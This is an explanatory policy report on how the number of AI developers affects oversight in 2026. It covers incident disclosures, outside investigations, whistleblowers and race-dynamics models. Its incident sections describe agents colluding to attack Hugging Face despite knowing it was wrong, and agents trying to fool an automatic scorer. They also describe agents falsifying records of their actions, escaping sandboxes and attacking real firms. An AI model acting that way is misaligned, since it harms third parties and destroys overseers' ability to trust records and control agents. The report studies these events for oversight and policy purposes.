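An overseer could use these disclosures even though no rival had detected anything. OpenAI eventually published 37 pages on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic released a transcript of its most worrying case. Meta's statement was thinner, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called it "very brief and vague". In a letter to Meta published in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the incidents as evidence about the whole industry's testing and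 called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. That argument would have been harder to make from one company's case alone, because the company could have called it a freak accident.

Developers can learn from each other's failures. Anthropic built new tests that imitated its own incidents and parts of OpenAI's. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The tests were simulations, so the models may behave differently against real targets.

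### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

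They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group. About 30 to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

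The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation. On 21 July the company had said that its models broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trials of these methods. Falsified records are more worrying for an overseer than stolen answers, because overseers depend on accurate records of what agents do.

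OpenAI limited what the three could examine. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the message boards that had appeared during training in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, although OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work. They wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, as with some details of how the main model was trained.

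A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite its authors back. The objection is fair about future access, but the published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and the authors set out the terms so that readers could judge them. The report's narrow scope is a bigger problem, because an overseer can learn from it what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped them in June.

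The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the material, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A rival's model would have been more independent. Having several developers makes such a model available, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its records.

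METR obtained broader terms from Anthropic. The agreement gives it eight weeks, which both sides can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. METR's general requests had gone further and included running the models involved and analysing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When two developers offer different terms, an investigator can ask the stricter one why it can't match the other. In November METR published a long report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that work was separate from its investigation of the break-ins, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

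### One contractor for four developers

Most of the cases occurred in tests run by Irregular, an outside security-testing company. These included the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies, and another involving OpenAI that was separate from the Hugging Face attack. In one scenario, Irregular invented a company for the models to attack, but the name turned out to match a real web domain. Because the test machines could reach the internet, some models attacked the real company.

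Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and that the models usually strayed only after hundreds of steps. That helps explain why nobody noticed. Irregular also traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that the later disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents arose in a different scenario and only one involved the matching name. All three involved an internet connection that should not have been there.

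Having four developers instead of one gave little more protection against this fault. They had separate owners, staff and models, but they all trusted the same contractor's test environment, and none of them checked it well enough to find the open connection. The contractor, Irregular, saw every customer's tests and was the only one in a position to recognise a pattern across companies. Yet it chose to publish its own account after its customers had given theirs, out of respect for their processes.

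A shared contractor can also fix a problem quickly for all the developers it serves. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Four developers with four separate contractors would have been less likely to suffer the same failure, but each might have had to discover a different one.

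Irregular's involvement cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, which began in a sandbox that OpenAI ran itself. The agents there broke out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models had no barrier to break through. But both companies had removed safeguards from capable models and then relied heavily on the sandbox to contain them. A single project that tested its models in the same way could have had either failure.

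### What a single secret project might have disclosed

No single government project existed, so how these events would have come to light under one is conjecture. The Hugging Face attack would probably still have become public, because Hugging Face detected it, reported it to the police and published before it knew who was responsible. The attacker's identity might well have stayed secret, because Hugging Face learned it from OpenAI, and a government project could have classified the link or asked the company to keep quiet.

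The cases Anthropic found would have been easier to hide. The victims it reached had noticed nothing, so disclosure depended on Anthropic's willingness to search old records and publish what it found. A sole developer would have had no competitor's announcement to prompt a search. It might have warned the victims privately and told no one else. Reporters might still have found out, as they did with Meta and Google, although people in a secret state project could face heavier penalties for talking to them.

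Under a single developer, a victim might also have had fewer places to turn for help. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like hacking. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it could run on its own machines. A single American project would not have removed that option, but an international project that suppressed all rivals might have.

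Much of this depends on secrecy rather than on the number of developers. A single project with a legal duty to report break-ins within days could have informed the public sooner than Google did. Separate private companies can also keep quiet, and the table lists delays of three, four and eight months. Having several developers helped in 2026 mainly because one company chose to publish and another responded. If OpenAI had not disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic might have had no reason to begin its review that week.

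### The proposed international registry

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee the whole industry. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The signatories also wanted developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They considered voluntary commitments insufficient. A few weeks earlier, leading American developers had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

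The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public list of AI incidents. It logged Meta's case in *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), but only after the press had reported it. The scientists' registry would be more useful to overseers if it received reports before the news was out, and a period of confidentiality could give victims time to repair their systems.

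Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. No government seems to have set up the proposed body by December.

Such a registry could work with one developer or many, but its coverage would depend on who had to report. If only developers had to, the registry would omit any incidents they failed to find, and Anthropic initially missed the January break-in. Requiring testing contractors to report as well would have covered Irregular, whose records held evidence from four developers.

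## Employees who speak out, leave or found a rival

The registry that scientists proposed in October 2026 would miss dangers that some employees take seriously but their managers dismiss. Overseers depend on employees to tell them about these dangers, and the number of possible employers affects how many employees are willing to speak.

### Why a second employer matters

The main benefit of a second employer is that employees can speak out without necessarily ending their careers. Suppose ten researchers know of the same serious fault and decide independently whether to speak. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, outsiders have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of hearing from at least one. If fear of losing a career cuts each person's chance to 2%, outsiders' chance falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why silence from a sole developer's staff would be weak evidence that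 nothing was wrong.

A second employer can also make a resignation more informative. Someone who leaves the only developer may just be tired of the work, while someone who moves to a rival still wants to do it and has compared the two. But people also change firms for better pay, so a resignation is most convincing when the person loses money by it. Protests from inside a single project would therefore be unusually convincing, since no rival could hire the protesters, but there would be fewer of them.

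A regulator who hears a departing engineer's warning may not know whether it is plausible. Researchers at rival developers use similar methods, so they can judge the warning, and they don't need her former employer's approval to do so.

The threat of leaving can give staff influence even if they stay. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for elite researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave those researchers great influence. OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Executives had other reasons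 to change course, including a political backlash and the summer's break-ins. This kind of influence also belongs mainly to people who would be hard to replace.

Several things weaken the protection that a second employer offers an employee who speaks out. Developers pay staff partly in shares that become theirs only after a set period, so leaving early can be expensive wherever she goes next. Confidentiality terms still bind her in the new job. The industry is also small, and a firm may avoid hiring a known critic. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because companies rarely explain why they turned someone down.

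### From Anthropic's founding to the "Right to Warn"

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). They cited concerns about governance, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes. Outsiders learned that some OpenAI insiders distrusted how it was run, but got little evidence for a regulator to check. The lasting change was a second employer with a reputation for caution, which later attracted other worried OpenAI staff.

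In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. This put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The episode showed outsiders that some employees who had left earlier may have had criticisms they could not afford to voice. Having other employers to go to would not have solved this problem, because Kokotajlo had already earned the money at stake.

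In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up anonymous reporting channels, tolerate open criticism and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter revealed little about any particular model, but it identified a legal gap that lawmakers in California and Washington later tried to close.

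### The letters and departures of 2026

By July 2026 employees were much less cautious about signing. According to Curi, more than 1,000 people at the developers backed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It argued that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight, but that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. The Greek news site Insider lists Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

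Signing the statement was much less risky once the bosses had signed too, so a signature is weaker evidence of personal conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal. Outsiders did learn from it that senior people at competing firms agreed on the problem. It is hard to credit the statement with a particular change, because news of the Hugging Face attack broke the same month and gave the companies a more immediate reason for the pauses that followed.

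Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a clearer effect. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He then concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

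Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had no financial interest in exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, and that he feared what the race would lead to. So there was no specific misconduct for a regulator to investigate. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets.

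The most useful information came from the experts who responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (both quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The probability is a personal estimate that outsiders cannot test. His statement that Anthropic lacks a plan is more useful to an overseer because it describes the state of work he leads.

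Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in office channels and encrypted chats, and some urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The message was not new to many of them. Sceptics suspected a coordinated campaign for global rules that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon did seek advice from people in the AI safety community, though he says he decided to leave on his own. A coordinated campaign could still be right about the danger, but expert agreement is weaker evidence if the experts belong to the same social circle and have read the same arguments, because, like similar reviewers, they may all miss the same flaw.

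Within days, the heads of competing developers, including Amodei in an essay on pacing, said publicly that the industry should slow down. Nine employees told The Irish Times that researchers had been meeting since the July attack to discuss what to do, so Coxon's resignation probably hastened a change that was already under way. The resignation also fits poorly with the claim that a second employer makes it safer to speak, because having a choice of employers let Coxon compare two companies, but Coxon then left the industry.

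### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks later, on 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had posted about the dangers of AI under their own names while they worked there, so the firings gave the remaining staff a reason for caution. In September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

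OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Greenblatt was one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

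The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three safety researchers. OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not said publicly what information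 the three are accused of mishandling.

Developers have secrets worth protecting, and Anthropic also excludes model designs from what its staff may share with METR. But a vague explanation can frighten people who have broken no rule, since they can't tell which conduct to avoid. The three researchers warned OpenAI's safety committees in a letter that the firings had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said he would demand an explanation (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case as a pretext to pull back from METR. It hasn't done so so far, and in November it gave deep access to four organisations, including METR.

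### What the law protects

California and the European Union now have whistleblower rules that apply to frontier developers, but the United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

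| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act |
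| The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, extended to AI Act breaches from August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's own channel or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |

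SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It forbids contracts that would prevent a protected report and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It partly addresses the 2024 letter, because a danger can qualify even if the company has broken no other law.

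The act's coverage is narrow, however. Coxon worked on pretraining rather than risk, so it would probably not have protected him. It also doesn't cover statements to the public. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had jobs closer to the act's definition, but its list of recipients leaves out outside evaluators such as METR, who may be best able to understand a report. A separate California rule voids most non-compete agreements. This may do more to preserve the option of a second employer, because it lets a researcher move directly to a rival.

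The European directive covers more people, and they can go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the AI Act, and most researchers at the leading developers work in the United States, where European protection against dismissal would be hard to use.

The federal bill would cover contractors and former staff, and its clause on specific dangers would apply nationwide. In late September Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers and that many incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress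 to expand the current proposals.

The European directive and SB 53 both put part of the burden of proof on the employer when a researcher is dismissed after giving a warning. Under the directive, once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify its action. Under SB 53, she has to show only that the report contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A dispute like the one in October might therefore depend on whether the researchers had made a report that the law protects and how well the company could document a breach of its confidentiality rules.

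### What staff of a classified project could disclose

If one government project replaced the companies and classified its work, its staff could not lawfully do what Coxon's colleagues did where that meant describing secret results in public. Unauthorised disclosure of some kinds of defence information carries up to ten years in prison under American law, and the duty of secrecy continues after an employee leaves.

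The permitted channels would depend on which agency ran the project. In an intelligence agency, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 would let an employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency's head and then follow directions on how to contact them securely.

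The act excludes differences of opinion about public policy. That might rule out the most important complaint a researcher could have, that the project was moving too fast for its safety work. A manager could call this a policy disagreement, and the law does not clearly contradict that.

An unhappy employee would also have few places to go, because the country would have no other frontier developer and most of what she knew would be secret. She could work on unclassified AI or look for another government job, but the government job might require a security clearance, and American courts rarely second-guess an agency's decision to withdraw one. A foreign developer might want to hire her, but she could commit a crime by using what she had learned.

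### Kokotajlo's argument against training in secret

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that secrecy would be dangerous even if the AGI developer's leaders meant well. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects its developer to hide it for months because it would fear public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown.

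Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to bring in outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that is more capable than people and that the group wrongly believes is safe. If the system turned out to be safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

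If a company hid its project from the White House, he argues, a whistleblower's warning might alarm the president enough that he would shut the project down. The company's leaders therefore have a reason to tell the president early and ask for his help with security. Once the president has approved the project, he is likely to regard anyone who exposes it as a traitor, and the rest of the government probably couldn't stop it without him.

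Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by encouraging rivals to race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out through spying. His historical example is the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would still keep model weights secret, but he would have developers publish the capabilities of their internal systems and their reasons for thinking them safe, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval.

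Kokotajlo's argument depends largely on whether rivals are already racing as hard as they can. If news of a breakthrough drew in more money or persuaded a hesitant government to start its own project, openness would speed up the race. He admits that he is not confident in his view. His argument is also against secrecy rather than consolidation. Private companies keep models in-house too, and a single project could in principle publish everything he asks for, although a government that built one for military advantage would be unlikely to do so.

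A defender of a classified project can reply that inspectors general and cleared legislators could take the place of whistleblowers without revealing anything to an enemy. An inspector general could read the test records and question the managers, whereas outsiders heard Coxon's opinion but not the evidence behind it, because he kept his former employers' secrets. Congress could also give the committees a permanent staff of cleared AI researchers and amend the 1998 act so that warnings about safety counted as urgent concerns.

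In August 2019 an intelligence officer used the 1998 act to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within the required seven days. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it in late September amid heavy public pressure. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020 and removed about 17 others in January 2025. The complaint did reach Congress despite resistance, but a president who has approved a project can remove the official who is supposed to report on it. Legislators could also understand the Ukraine complaint without technical knowledge, whereas they would need experts to judge a claim about a misaligned model. If there were a single secret project, most of the qualified people would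 work for it.

### When the people who leave start a competitor

The freedom to leave also has a downside for safety. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Six years later, people who had lost confidence in OpenAI's governance founded Anthropic, which now shares the lead with OpenAI. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence may become another frontier developer. In each case the founders could believe that a more careful group should be at the frontier, and their competitors could treat the newcomer as another reason to hurry. Stanciuc describes the same reasoning among employees, who see the danger but keep working because they expect a less careful company to take the lead if they stop.

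Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic. It might have used a longer lead to do more testing, or it might have released its models just as quickly to earn money. Without Anthropic, Coxon would also have had no second frontier developer with a reputation for safety to try before he decided that the whole race was the problem.

Employees can also leave without founding a rival. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group. Such moves give overseers some of the expertise they lack. However, non-profits can rarely match a developer's pay, and METR sees only what developers agree to show it. A single national project would prevent its critics from founding a domestic rival. If it classified what they knew, they would also be less useful to an outside evaluator.

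## Race pressure in theory and in 2026

Managers may share their researchers' fear of being overtaken by a less careful company. A simple mathematical model shows how the number of developers affects this race pressure, and the events of 2026 provide a partial check on the model.

### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

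Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose all abilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Undercutting gains it nothing as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = min(1, D/e).

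For example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can set s = 0.5 and still win if e = 0.2. The runner-up would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by letting the leader win, and no more than 0.4 by cutting its own safety enough to win. If e = 1, a leader with the same lead can set s no higher than 0.1.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If teams' abilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, this is also the winner's average safety, which is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. With e = 0.2, the winner's average safety rises to about 0.81 and 0.61. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, so it chooses a safety level of 1.

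In these examples, enmity matters more than whether there are two teams or five. Five teams that don't much mind losing to each other (0.61) are safer than two bitter enemies (0.33). Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams. A merger could increase the danger if it made the remaining teams more hostile, for instance by alarming a foreign government.

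### What rivals know about each other

The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues compared the public case with two others. In one, no team knows any ability, even its own, which they thought was close to the state of AI research in 2013 because nobody knew how hard the problem was. In the other, each team knows only its own ability. Their formulas give these average levels of safety when abilities range from 0 to 1:

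| Enmity | Teams | No abilities known | Own ability known | All abilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout. A team that knows nothing can't tell when it is narrowly behind and could take the lead by cutting safety slightly. This seems to be an argument against publishing comparisons such as Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied. A tie means D is close to 0, and if abilities are public, the leader then can't take more than minimal precautions without risking its lead.

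But developers in 2026 know a good deal about their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. When enmity is low, publishing abilities makes the race safer, because a leader that can see it is well ahead needn't guard against a close rival. Publication can also make the race more dangerous. If abilities range from 0 to 4 instead, so that ability matters more than cutting corners, two bitter enemies cause a disaster 23% of the time when abilities are public and 8% when they are private.

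Scores would also be hard to keep secret among companies that can buy access to each other's products, and secrecy would deprive overseers of information they need. The finding applies only to comparisons of ability. A scorecard that compares precautions may reassure a company that its rivals haven't cut theirs.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when information is private. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and abilities between 0 and 4, the risk of disaster is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

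### How well the assumptions fit

The theoretical model has one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies sell similar products at once and leads last a few months, so a runner-up still earns money and has less reason to gamble. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. But the summer's break-ins included one by an AI model from Meta, which was not leading. If any developer can cause a serious accident, adding developers is more dangerous than the theoretical model implies.

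The model also has no regulator. In LessWrong's *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that Armstrong add one. Suppose a law prevents every team from choosing a safety level below 0.5. With full enmity (e = 1) and public abilities, a leader ahead by D can choose 0.5 + D, up to 1, because the runner-up can't legally cut its safety enough to overtake. Average safety rises from 0.33 to 0.79 for two teams and from 0.17 to 0.66 for five, so five teams under this law are about twice as safe as two without it. The calculation assumes that the regulator can measure safety and catch anyone who cheats, which no regulator can yet do reliably.

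Another assumption is that safety precautions always slow a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work well. A programming agent that cheats on its tests, for instance, is both less safe and less useful. If precautions slow teams only half as much, average safety for bitter enemies with public abilities rises to 0.58 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Slowing down may also delay some safety research, because researchers need capable models to study, an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing.

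Finally, the lone developer is careful because the model assumes that precautions have no drawback except the risk of losing the race. That assumption favours consolidation. A real developer without rivals would still pay for tests and lose revenue while it waited for the results. It might also take risks to please a president or because it underestimated the danger. And a single national project would still have foreign competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between countries could weaken safety rules as well as safety practices.

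### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the model, in which a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. It is also strong evidence of race pressure, because Anthropic's founders had set out to be more cautious than their rivals. But the change concerned the company's future conduct and doesn't show that it had released anything unsafe.

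The companies were more cautious after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. The two-week pause covered training meant for products, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

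A longer interruption followed in September. After an agent bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks during internal tests.

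These pauses are hard to explain under a strict reading of the model. OpenAI gave up time in a close race, though no law or agreement required it to. The attack had probably changed its managers' estimate of the risk, and another public failure would have hurt the company. But all the pauses followed incidents, so they are better evidence that companies react to accidents than that they prevent them.

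The pauses were also short compared with the "extra year or two" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped to gain by slowing down. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the previous version and eight days after Anthropic released its new flagship. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had finished its safety work or felt it couldn't wait any longer.

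California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. He also accused the company of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the case could force it to produce internal records about how it weighed growth and speed against safety.

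### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He had become more worried because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

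His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would first admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

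Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Elon Musk also supported Amodei but expected research to continue at much the same speed. In a reply quoted by Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model. It would also widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can examine.

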